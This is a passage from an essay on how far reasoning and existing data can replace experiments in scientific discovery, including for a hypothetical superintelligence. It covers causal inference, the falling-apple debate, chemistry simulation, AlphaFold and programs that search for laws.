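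Eberhardt and colleagues make the problem easier than it usually is by assuming no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in which cases enter the data. They conjecture that with hidden common causes, N single-variable experiments or 2 log₂(N) multi-variable ones would be enough for N variables. For 16 variables, that is 16 or 8 experiments. They also assume that each experiment reveals every statistical relationship perfectly, though a real one might need thousands of samples to do so. Someone who can already rule out some of the possible causal graphs may need fewer experiments.

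### Causal knowledge as part of planning

Defenders of the claim that prediction and planning suffice can answer that planning already includes causal knowledge, since a planner must predict the effects of each action. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that supports this. The theorem covers an agent that learns of a change to its environment and must then make a decision without practice under the new conditions. If the agent decides nearly as well as possible after every change in a large set, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. The model becomes exact as the decisions become perfect.

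The proof uses mixtures of changes. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a lamp will be on. It learns that somebody will put a switch up with probability q and otherwise force the lamp off. If putting the switch up lights the lamp with probability p, "on" is the better guess only when q × p is more than one half. An agent that changes its guess at q = 0.625 is therefore acting as though p were 0.8. One can reconstruct the whole model by working backwards in this way from the direct causes of success to their own causes.

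Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that is new to the doctor. The doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms to judge the patients' risks well from the first day. Conversely, an agent with the right causal model can work out good decisions for any goal that depends on the same variables.

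The theorem doesn't show how an agent acquires its causal model. Richens and Everitt write that an agent still can't learn one if its training data don't determine it. Rewarding an agent for coping with many changes gives it an incentive to learn causes, but doesn't provide the evidence it needs to learn them. The theorem also requires the agent to succeed under changes to every relevant variable, which no one could demand of a real agent. An agent that copes with fewer changes might have only part of the model.

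The result also doesn't establish how an agent thinks. The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* compares it with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which lets one reconstruct a utility function from an agent's choices without showing that the agent stores or uses one. The post also objects that real agents must detect a change with their own senses, whereas the agents in the paper learn of it directly. One of the paper's authors replied that coping with an unannounced change is harder, so an agent that can do it must also have the causal knowledge.

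The original proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it to agents whose actions change their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about goals that take several steps. Suppose an agent can handle sequences of up to 101 sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible. If an action has a 50% chance of some result, one can recover that figure from the agent's choices to within about 7.5 percentage points. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain a world model, since it can pick the best action without knowing how likely that action is to work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability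 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

An agent's success at a single goal is much weaker evidence about its model of the world than success at many goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) notes that different models can lead to the same best behaviour, and finds that training on a variety of goals helps determine which model an agent has.

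These theorems support treating causal knowledge as part of good planning rather than as a separate capacity. A passive observer is limited by access to evidence, since even a perfect reasoner could not choose between models A and B without an intervention or an extra assumption.

### When observation is enough

People do learn causes without running experiments, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating their theorem as proof that this is impossible. Observational data can be enough to answer a causal question when combined with the right assumptions. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field, describes causal inference as needing assumptions beyond those required to study associations.

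Assumptions about the shape of the noise can help us identify the causal direction. Models A and B are indistinguishable because everything in them is Gaussian. Suppose instead that X causes Y as in model A, but X and the noise are each spread evenly over a limited range. The spread of Y is then the same at every value of X. But Y can reach its maximum only when X and the noise are both at theirs, so the spread of X shrinks to nothing as Y approaches its maximum. We can infer from this asymmetry that X causes Y. Ibeling and Icard cite a general result that observation alone can identify every model if all effects are linear, the noise is not Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes.

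It is hard to know whether such assumptions hold. Data might show that the effects aren't linear, but they can't rule out a hidden common cause, because some hidden variable could always have produced the same data. Ibeling and Icard argue more generally that assumptions strong enough to justify causal conclusions can't be verified statistically.

Knowing which variable comes first rules out some causal models but not all of them. If X always comes before Y, then Y can't be causing X, which eliminates model B. But X and Y could still have a common cause, the case that *Directed Information* (2026) uses to distinguish dependence from causal effect. For example, a barometer falls before a storm because low pressure causes both, and forcing the needle down does not bring rain. In the opening example, a hidden cause could produce the same correlation of 0.8 even if X always came first, and setting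 X to 2 would still leave Y at an average of 0.

Natural experiments are often more convincing than other observational evidence. In 1854 the physician John Snow compared London households whose water came from two companies. One company drew water from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage, while the other had moved its intake upstream. In the first weeks of that year's cholera epidemic, there were 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among the first company's customers and 37 among the second's. Snow had not assigned anyone to a company, but the pipes ran down the same streets and served rich and poor alike, so he could argue that the water was the only important difference. A superintelligence with access to the world's records would presumably find many more such cases than people have, but it would still depend on someone or something having changed the right variable for reasons unrelated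 to the outcome.

Knowledge of the mechanism can also replace an intervention. Suppose a hidden gene might make people both smoke and develop cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene affects tar only through smoking, an analyst can measure how smoking changes tar and how tar changes the cancer rate among people who smoke the same amount. Combining the two gives the effect of smoking, even if nobody measures the gene. Pearl called this the front-door criterion. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) motivates such methods with the effect of a mother's stress on her unborn child, which no one could ethically test by experiment. The answer depends on the causal assumptions being right, and confidence in them may rest on earlier experiments.

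### Learning from other people's interventions

Pearl argued that a system trained only to fit observed data stays at the level of association, whatever score it optimises. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive data need not be observational. Someone who only reads about an experiment still learns from experimental results, and the text that language models learn from is full of experiments, debugging sessions and explanations of what went wrong.

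They tested whether an agent could also learn from such records how to experiment. In one set-up, an expert program faced five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every round. It intervened on each variable in turn, then chose the best action for raising a target variable. A neural network learned only by imitating records of the expert's actions, which never included a case in which D affected E, directly or indirectly. They then let the network act for itself in systems where D was an important influence on E. It discovered the link by intervening and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched those of simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

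A second test had ten variables, and a signal marked the five that were relevant in each round. The network learned to intervene once on each relevant variable and ignore the others, even for combinations missing from its training records. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples in which success depended on one of two features of an object, such as its colour or shape. Chinchilla could then find out by experiment that success now depended on a third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

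Lampinen and colleagues found that the imitating network had to intervene in the new system during the test, because watching it was not enough. A machine can learn from records how to experiment, but it still needs new evidence about a system that nobody has manipulated. The tests used small systems without feedback loops, and the researchers expected active training to produce more reliable strategies.

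Later work has made the task more realistic. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports that interventions help learned models handle larger groups of agents than they trained on, but concludes that learning robust causal structure from raw, correlated sensor readings with few interventions is practically intractable. Language models now run series of experiments in simulated systems. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the models' errors to how they design the experiments rather than to the conclusions they draw.

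## How far existing data and simulation can replace experiments

A machine that can't run an experiment may still be able to work out the result, either from measurements somebody has already made or by calculating it from known laws. Scientists regularly answer many questions in these ways. But neither method would help the machine choose between models A and B if the existing data included no intervention and nobody knew the mechanism.

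### The falling apple

The best-known claim about how much existing data can yield comes from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars start to flicker in a pattern that sends one bit a second. The first 4,194,304 bits form a grid, and a new grid arrives every ten years. Researchers work out that the grids are pictures of a five-dimensional space, and by the third grid they have a good theory of how objects move there.

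Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He says that a superintelligence with a webcam, updating perfectly by Bayes' rule, would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. In general relativity, Einstein's theory, gravity is a curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky adds that the machine might still prefer Newton's older theory, in which masses attract one another.

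Yudkowsky accepts that data can only reveal so much. On average, one extra bit rules out at most half of the remaining probability. But within this limit, a small amount of data can still reveal a lot. Under the Solomonoff prior, a theory whose program is 1,000 bits longer than its rival's starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely, and 1,000 well-chosen bits could make up the difference. A single uncompressed frame from a basic webcam has more than 7 million bits. Yudkowsky also thinks the laws of physics are fairly simple. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces about 60 years before Einstein needed it, so a good enough mathematician could have the ingredients of general relativity ready before seeing an apple fall.

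Yudkowsky and Soares returned to Einstein in 2025, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their book's supplement. They say that general relativity was not tested on new data for eight years, until astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse. Careful thinkers, they argue, did not have to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves a little on each orbit, and Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds of this movement per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein's theory gave the right figure with no adjustable numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the rule that only new observations count as a crutch for scientists who might otherwise fool themselves or cheat.

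Their dates need correcting. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. The eight years run from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction for the bending of starlight that was half the correct size. Mercury wasn't a wholly independent check either, because a 1913 version of the theory gave 18 arcseconds, and Einstein later listed this among his reasons for abandoning it. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the final theory's exact fit was strong evidence, and under Bayes' rule it doesn't matter when the data arrived.

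Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, also treats general relativity as a discovery made with very little data, but Einstein's data were unusually precise. Urbain Le Verrier found the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in 1859 using timings of the planet's passages across the Sun that went back to 1697. Loránd Eötvös had used a delicate balance to show that different materials fall at the same rate to within about one part in 20 million. Einstein's case therefore supports the claim that a great thinker can do without a new experiment when the old ones were good enough, but it is much weaker evidence about what anyone could learn from a webcam.

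### What the frames contain

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the apple claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The physicist grants that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further across the picture than marks near its edge, and some marks disappear round the side. This suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame lets the machine detect acceleration. Further frames of the same fall add less and less.

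Newton's law of gravity is much harder to infer, because the frames don't show masses attracting each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times that force. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each apple would move about a nanometre, or roughly ten atoms' width. (titotal gives a smaller distance because the acceleration used is ten times too low.) A video would show two apples falling side by side without visibly approaching each other, which would look like evidence against attraction between masses to anyone who didn't know about the Earth.

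titotal lists simpler explanations that fit the same frames:

- The camera is in a spaceship that is accelerating steadily.
- The ground exerts a constant force on everything.
- Objects carry an unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground.
- Objects naturally accelerate unless something stops them.

Newton's explanation needs an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away than the apple. The frames also can't show that gravity weakens with the square of distance. Over a fall of one metre, Newton's law and a constant force give final positions for the apple that differ by only about a twenty-thousandth of a millimetre, whereas one pixel might cover a millimetre. Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by even less.

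Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues that nobody makes such a measurement by accident. titotal also tricked readers by using computer graphics for the post's pictures of an apple and some grass. The software that made them included neither theory of gravity.

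Readers of the post who defended Yudkowsky replied that a program for the laws of physics might take up less than a kilobyte, while the pictures contain megabytes. Others answered that the laws are the short part of a complete hypothesis, which also needs "bridging laws" to connect the physics to the pixels. It has to specify a planet, an apple, a camera and how the camera turns light into numbers. The Solomonoff prior penalises this part as heavily as the laws, so it may favour stranger physics with a simpler route to the pixels. The defenders thought that even the bridging laws might fit into a megabyte or so.

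As with models A and B, evidence can't favour one theory over another if both gave it the same probability. This holds however large the pictures are compared with the length of the theory. Suppose the program for general relativity is 1,000 bits longer than one for constant acceleration, and both predict the same pixels. General relativity will be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely whether there are three frames or three million. Yudkowsky states the principle himself when he says that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

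Some readers suggested that shadows, reflections and coloured fringes in the picture might lead a superintelligence to the laws of light, and from there to relativity. This is a better route than the apple's fall, but a webcam reduces the spectrum to three broad colour channels and so loses most of the detail that physicists used.

Yudkowsky may therefore be right that a superintelligence would invent general relativity, since a machine that considers every short program would include the theory among its candidates before it receives any data. titotal reads him as also claiming that the frames would make the theory likely enough to be useful, and that claim fails. titotal adds that no real AI would have so little data. A machine trained on human records already has general relativity in its training data, so the argument matters mainly for questions on which those records, like the webcam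 frames, contain plenty of data but little that bears on the answer.

People can sometimes work out a lot from an unexplained message. In a small contest in 2022, a LessWrong user gave readers two weeks to work out how an unlabelled file was generated. They did it in two days, according to *alien message contest solution*. The file came from a simple repeated rule, but it stored decimal numbers in a standard computer format that real aliens would be unlikely to choose.

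### What data imply and what a machine can compute

Even if the answer is in the data, finding it may take too much work. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes between the most that anyone could infer from some data and what a real system can infer in the time available. If someone says they have three siblings, including a brother and a sister, no intelligence can deduce the sex of the third from that statement alone. By contrast, a map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through 200 cities, but there are more than 10³⁷² possible routes, too many to compare one by one.

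The essay claims that solving the route problem exactly for a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the universe has existed. That is true if a computer tries every route, but mathematicians have found methods that rule out most routes without checking them. One team solved a case with 85,900 locations in 2006. Better algorithms can therefore close much of the gap between what data imply and what a machine can compute, although no known method is fast for every map.

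The essay's broader argument is that a learner can skip steps only by reusing ideas it already has, whether it learned them earlier or its designers built them in. The author therefore thinks that a superintelligence that knows nothing about the world is impossible, and that training any AI from scratch will take a lot of data and time.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary positions, and it learned to predict orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula, full of sines and cosines, for each of five sets of solar systems. It did not produce Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely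 proportional to the square of the distance. When they gave a comparison model the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

The failure was not due to missing data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a similar network to represent Newtonian forces by changing three things. First, they entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. The original network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring labels meant neighbouring places. Second, they added noise to the positions in training so that small errors would not build up. Third, they limited the network's input to the most recent positions. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Johannes Kepler did, whereas with a short one it had to calculate the planet's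 acceleration and developed an internal representation of the force.

In Newton's theory, a planet's present position and the one just before it are enough to calculate the next. The researchers knew this and designed the network accordingly. A machine facing an unknown law would have to find the right restriction itself, perhaps by trying many, but this would take only thought and computation, without a laboratory.

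Researchers have begun to try the historical version of the test on language models. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it could rediscover general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in Nature, describes some early attempts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it experimental results such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. The model mostly failed, even when Hla described the falling-lift thought experiment that had first led Einstein towards general relativity.

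Another team, led by Nick Levine, built a model with a cut-off of 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because some training documents had the wrong dates. Such leaks make successes hard to trust. Failures are also weak evidence, because there is far less text from before 1900 than today's best models train on, and a weak model may fail to draw a conclusion that a stronger one would draw from the same text.

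### Why known laws do not make chemistry easy

Since 1926, physicists have had the equation that governs ordinary chemistry. Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that the only remaining difficulty was that applying the laws exactly gave equations too complicated to solve. Computers have reduced that difficulty but have not removed it.

Electrons in a molecule repel one another, so a calculation can't treat them one at a time. An exact method considers every way of distributing the electrons among a set of orbitals, which are the patterns an electron's wave can take. With a modest set of 24 orbitals, the 10 electrons of a water molecule have about 1.8 billion arrangements. Benzene has 42 electrons, and a calculation of the same quality uses 114 orbitals, which allow about 10⁴⁵ arrangements. A calculation in 2024 handled about a trillion. Doubling the size of a molecule roughly squares the number of arrangements,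 so faster computers extend the method only to slightly larger molecules.

Chemists therefore use approximations.

| Method | Effect on cost of doubling the molecule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact treatment of a given set of orbitals | roughly squares the number of arrangements | feasible only for very small molecules |
| Coupled cluster, the usual standard for accuracy | 128 times | unreliable when bonds are breaking and for some metals |
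| Density functional theory | about 8 times | depends on a formula that nobody knows exactly |
| Force fields, which treat atoms as balls joined by springs | 2 to 4 times | most cannot model chemical reactions |

Density functional theory is the most widely used quantum method. It replaces the positions of all the electrons with their density at each point in space, a much simpler quantity. A 1964 theorem shows that the density determines the exact energy, but doesn't give the formula. The usual approximations underestimate the energy needed to free an electron in a semiconductor, often by about half. Many also miss the weak attraction between molecules that don't share electrons, unless chemists add a correction.

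Small errors in energy can cause large errors in the predicted speed of a reaction, because the speed depends exponentially on the reaction's energy barrier. One popular version of the theory underestimates these barriers by around 4 kilocalories per mole on average. At room temperature, an error of that size makes the predicted speed about 850 times too high. A chemist could still use the method to discard hopeless candidates, but would want to test the rest.

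Better approximations can replace some of those tests. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported training a neural network, Skala, to supply the unknown formula, using a large set of computationally demanding, highly accurate calculations. Its typical error was about 1 kilocalorie per mole for the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms. The training data came almost entirely from computation, so this progress came from working out the consequences of known laws. A superintelligence could presumably go much further, and quantum computers should make some of the exact calculations feasible.

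Biological systems are also hard to simulate because of their scale. A simulation of a moving protein has to advance in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, because longer steps make it unstable. Simulating one millisecond therefore takes about 500 billion steps. In 2010, an American research group needed a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate a single small protein for that long. A human cell contains billions of proteins and may take a day to divide. No one has a complete list of what is in a particular cell and where, so even a perfect simulator would also need someone to measure the cell's starting state.

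### Chaos and the cost of a longer forecast

In some systems the starting point has to be extremely precise. A system is chaotic if small differences in how it starts grow exponentially. If δ is the initial error, the error after time t is roughly

δ · 2^(t/d)

where d is the time it takes to double. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half. Each extra day of useful forecast then requires initial measurements that are about 1.6 times as precise, and ten extra days require measurements 100 times as precise. A cleverer forecaster can remove errors in the model but can't deduce a wind speed that nobody measured if the other data leave it open.

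Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that reducing measurement errors extends weather forecasts by less and less, because errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large storms. Each halving of the smallest errors adds less time than the last, and the total may never exceed a few weeks. The exact limit is uncertain. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim reported in 2025 that an AI weather model could make useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead after they adjusted its starting conditions. But they used data on the later weather to choose those adjustments, and AI weather models may understate how fast small errors grow.

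Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, uses the weather as an example of predictions that need exponentially more measurements as they reach further ahead. He also points out that a limit on prediction doesn't imply that people are close to it. Chaos is a poor argument for experiments anyway, since one trial in a chaotic system may not show what will happen the next time. Many practical questions are about averages, which can be stable even when the details aren't. For example, an aircraft designer needs to know a wing's average lift, but not the path of each eddy behind it.

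### AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. For 50 years biologists tried to predict the shape from the sequence of molecules in the chain. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, came close to experimental accuracy for many proteins in a 2020 competition. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins. Many biologists now consult a predicted structure when they would once have spent months on an experiment or gone without one.

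AlphaFold's success depended on laboratory work. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had solved and deposited in a public database since 1971. At a commonly estimated $100,000 each, those structures would have cost about $17 billion to solve. AlphaFold also compares each protein's sequence with those of related proteins that biologists have recorded in many species. These sequences are in effect experimental results too, because they come from variants that survived evolution. If two parts of the chain tend to change together as species evolve, they are probably in contact.

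AlphaFold used the results of past experiments to replace future ones, producing more than 1,000 predictions for each structure solved by experiment. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and it was not designed to predict how a single mutation will alter a protein's shape or stability. Its success does not extend to questions that lack a comparable database, such as how a new drug will affect a whole person.

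A more efficient learner would have needed fewer structures. OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold, was nearly as accurate when retrained on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set. This suggests that much of the data was redundant. It doesn't prove that 10,000 structures would have been enough to invent AlphaFold, because DeepMind's engineers had the full database when they designed it. Nobody knows how few structures a superintelligence would have needed.

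### Robots that practise in simulation

Yudkowsky and Soares mention robots as a case where thinking has replaced testing, since AI systems can sometimes learn to control them using only simulation. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube with about 13,000 years' worth of simulated practice, more than any laboratory could have given a physical hand. The real hand finished the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time.

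The main technique is to vary whatever the designers don't know. They run the simulation with many values for friction, weight and delays, and the controller learns to cope with all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence could similarly list its ten best guesses about how the world works and build a device that would succeed under any of them. This removes the need for a test if the truth is within the range considered and one design can work across that whole range. It fails if reality contains something the simulation left out.

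The clearest successes of training in simulation have come from drone racing. Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, beat three human champions in 2023 after training in simulation for less than an hour of computer time. Its designers had also used recordings of some real flights to correct the simulator's errors in modelling the drone's motion and perception. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a race against human champions in Abu Dhabi. Its controller had also learned by trial and error in simulation.

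Flight suits this approach because a few well-known equations describe a drone's motion, and a cheap computer can solve them faster than real time. The engineers still needed measurements from a few flights, but learning by trial and error on real drones would have taken millions of attempts and broken many drones.

### Gödel's theorem and computational irreducibility

Some people think mathematics proves that experiments are indispensable. In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) writes that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the physicist Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility guarantee that "no purely computational system can discover all truths about nature". Duraisamy concludes that AI systems have to probe reality through experiments and simulations.

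Gödel's theorem shows that for any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a computer could list, there is a statement about whole numbers that the axioms neither prove nor refute. A laboratory would not help with that statement. If the statement is that every whole number has some property, an experiment could check only finitely many cases, which a computer can do by itself. Scientists also don't need to discover all truths. They want to know whether a particular drug works or a particular shaft will crack, and Gödel's theorem doesn't show that the answers to such questions are unprovable.

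The theorem is also unnecessary for the conclusion. A computer can decide every statement in some weaker systems of arithmetic, which have addition but no multiplication. Somebody with a complete theory of that kind would still have to look through a telescope to count Jupiter's moons. Observation is necessary because many worlds are logically possible, and we have to find out which one we live in. Duraisamy also cites Roger Penrose's view that human insight goes beyond any algorithm, but if Penrose were right, that would be a reason to employ people rather than to run experiments.

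Stephen Wolfram argues that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what happens after a million steps is to work through all of them. This limits how much reasoning can shorten a calculation, but a computer given the rules and the starting point can still do the calculation without an experiment, and sometimes much faster than nature does. For example, astronomers can simulate millions of years of planetary motion in hours.

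If the only way to predict a process is to simulate every step, and the simulation costs more than running the process itself, then an experiment is the cheapest way to learn what will happen. The Wright brothers used their wind tunnel in this way. How often experiments are cheaper depends on the problem and the price of computing, and nobody has proved that they always will be for any large part of science.

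Duraisamy has a better example in Michael Faraday, who discovered in 1831 that magnetism can produce an electric current. The equations now used to calculate the effect came three decades later, so Faraday could not have simulated it. The record did contain a hint, since Hans Christian Ørsted had found in 1820 that a current moves a compass needle, and several people had wondered whether a magnet might in turn produce a current. Most of them looked for a steady current near a steady magnet and found none. Faraday was also looking for a steady effect when he saw his needle twitch as he connected the battery and again as he disconnected it.

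## Inventing hypotheses and new concepts

Seeing the needle twitch led Faraday to a hypothesis he had not considered, that a current flows only while the magnetism is changing. Bayesian updating could not have added this hypothesis, because it only moves probability between hypotheses already under consideration.

Scoring a system on its predictions rewards it for finding the right hypothesis but doesn't give it a method for coming up with new ones. AIXI avoids this problem by starting with every computable hypothesis, but a real machine has to generate its hypotheses, and people disagree about whether this takes more than a well-directed search.

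### Abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three kinds of inference in the 19th century and illustrated them with a bag of beans. In deduction, we know that all the beans in the bag are white and that these beans came from it, so we conclude that they are white. In induction, we take several handfuls from the bag, find only white beans, and conclude that all the beans in the bag are white. In abduction, we find some white beans on the table next to a bag of white beans and guess that they came from it. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion, but Peirce thought only abduction introduces new ideas.

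Peirce later described abduction as an argument. We observe a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So we have reason to suspect that A is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A already appears in the second step, so somebody must have thought of A before the argument starts. We can use this argument, like Bayes' rule, to judge when a hypothesis deserves attention, but it doesn't explain how anyone comes up with the hypothesis.

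Peirce himself attributed good guesses to instinct. Trillions of hypotheses might account for a given fact, he wrote, yet physicists get close to the right one within about a dozen guesses. He thought evolution had tuned human minds to the world. In Bayesian terms, people start with a good prior. Evolution less plausibly explains good guesses about subjects our ancestors never encountered. *Charles Sanders Peirce and the Abduction of Einstein* (2016), which uses abduction to explain how physicists arrive at laws, concedes that common sense gives little guidance on such subjects and can lead us astray.

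### Conjecture and explanation

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that no amount of data yields a theory. In his view, scientists make bold conjectures and then try to refute them, and how they come up with the conjectures is a question for psychology. This account distinguishes inventing a theory from extrapolating data, but it doesn't imply that invention requires a special gift. Popper later compared conjectures to mutations, most of which natural selection eliminates. A machine that generated theories almost at random and tested them rigorously would fit his account quite well.

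The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, thinks that AI researchers have mistaken extrapolation for knowledge. In a 2012 essay he recalled that before 2000 he had seen thousands of calendars, all showing a year that began with 19. He was not surprised when this changed, because he understood how calendars work. His example is a good objection to a machine that expects whatever it has seen most often, but a poor one to a machine that looks for short programs, because "add one to the year" is a very short program that fits all the calendars and predicts the change.

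In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but can't explain it. Given the design of a spaceship, the oracle could tell us that the ship would explode, but not how to prevent it. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine a similar oracle and say that it would not satisfy scientists, because they also want to understand.

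With unlimited computing power, a planner could submit every possible design to the oracle and choose one that worked. A real engineer can try only a few designs, and needs some idea of why the first ship exploded to choose the second. Krenn and Champion draw on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. If he is right, one practical use of explanations is to save computation, so a superintelligence running on real computers would need them even though an unlimited predictor would not.

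### Searching for laws

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber regards discovery as compression, a search for the shortest program that reproduces the observations. Such a search would find new theories without a separate mechanism for inventing them, but it has to be guided. There are about 10³⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, and a computer testing a billion billion every second would need 40,000 years to test them all.

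BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues developed from the late 1970s, was one of the first programs to search for laws with some guidance. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. If the result was constant, it reported a law. The table applies these rules to three planets, with distances in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun and periods in years.

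| Planet | Distance from the Sun (D) | Orbital period (P) | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. Johannes Kepler published this law in 1619. King (2026) says in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that BACON was important because it broke part of scientific discovery down into explicit operations that a machine could carry out.

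The sociologist Harry Collins objects, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), that BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted Kepler's laws. It did not collect the data or separate them from noise. The objection is sound, and the choice of columns strengthens it. Astronomers see only a planet's position in the sky. Kepler could work out its distance from the Sun because Nicolaus Copernicus had put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits. Whoever gave BACON the column of distances had therefore also given it Copernicus's idea.

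Later programs had similar help. AI Feynman, a program that looks for the simplest equation to fit a table of numbers, recovered all 100 equations in a test set taken mostly from a physics textbook, while earlier software had recovered 71. But Djajadikerta points out in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that such programs get clean data with the variables already chosen. Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, from the 1970s, reportedly rediscovered prime numbers, but many of its concepts were already implicit in how he had written mathematics into the program.

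Programs can introduce some new quantities. A later version of BACON detected when the same object repeatedly required the same unexplained number, and assigned that number to the object as a property. It arrived at specific heat this way from temperature records of mixed liquids. This is a small but real example of inventing a concept by search. King still considers it unresolved how a machine could change the language it uses to describe things and invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

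### New language

Collins thinks people solve this problem in groups. Nobody spoke English before there was a group of English speakers, he writes, and no individual controls how the language develops. Similarly, people learn a science by spending time among its practitioners. At the frontier, scientists are still deciding what to look for and what counts as a result, and they have to invent language for problems nobody foresaw. Language models imitate members of a group by analysing what the group has already written, so Collins thinks they can't take part in that work.

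He accepts that computers can discover things. He calls molecular biology "hypernormal" science because its practitioners agree on what the entities are and mainly lack the resources to explore all the possibilities. A computer can do well there for the same reasons it does well at chess.

Faraday's correspondence gives Collins some support. In 1834 Faraday needed a new word for the place where a current enters a liquid, because the existing word, "pole", suggested attraction. He wrote to William Whewell, a Cambridge scholar, who proposed "anode" for that place and "cathode" for the place where the current leaves. Two people made the language together, but it isn't clear why a machine could not have written Faraday's letters. It would have had to notice that the old word was misleading and have somebody to discuss the problem with.

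Collins's argument is strongest against a language model whose weights stay fixed after training, because it would encounter a new term only in its input text. The argument is weaker against a system that talks to working scientists every day and keeps learning from them. His own answer to whether AI can mimic human intelligence is "Not yet". If he is right, part of what AI lacks is access to a community rather than a mental capacity.

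### Einstein's starting point

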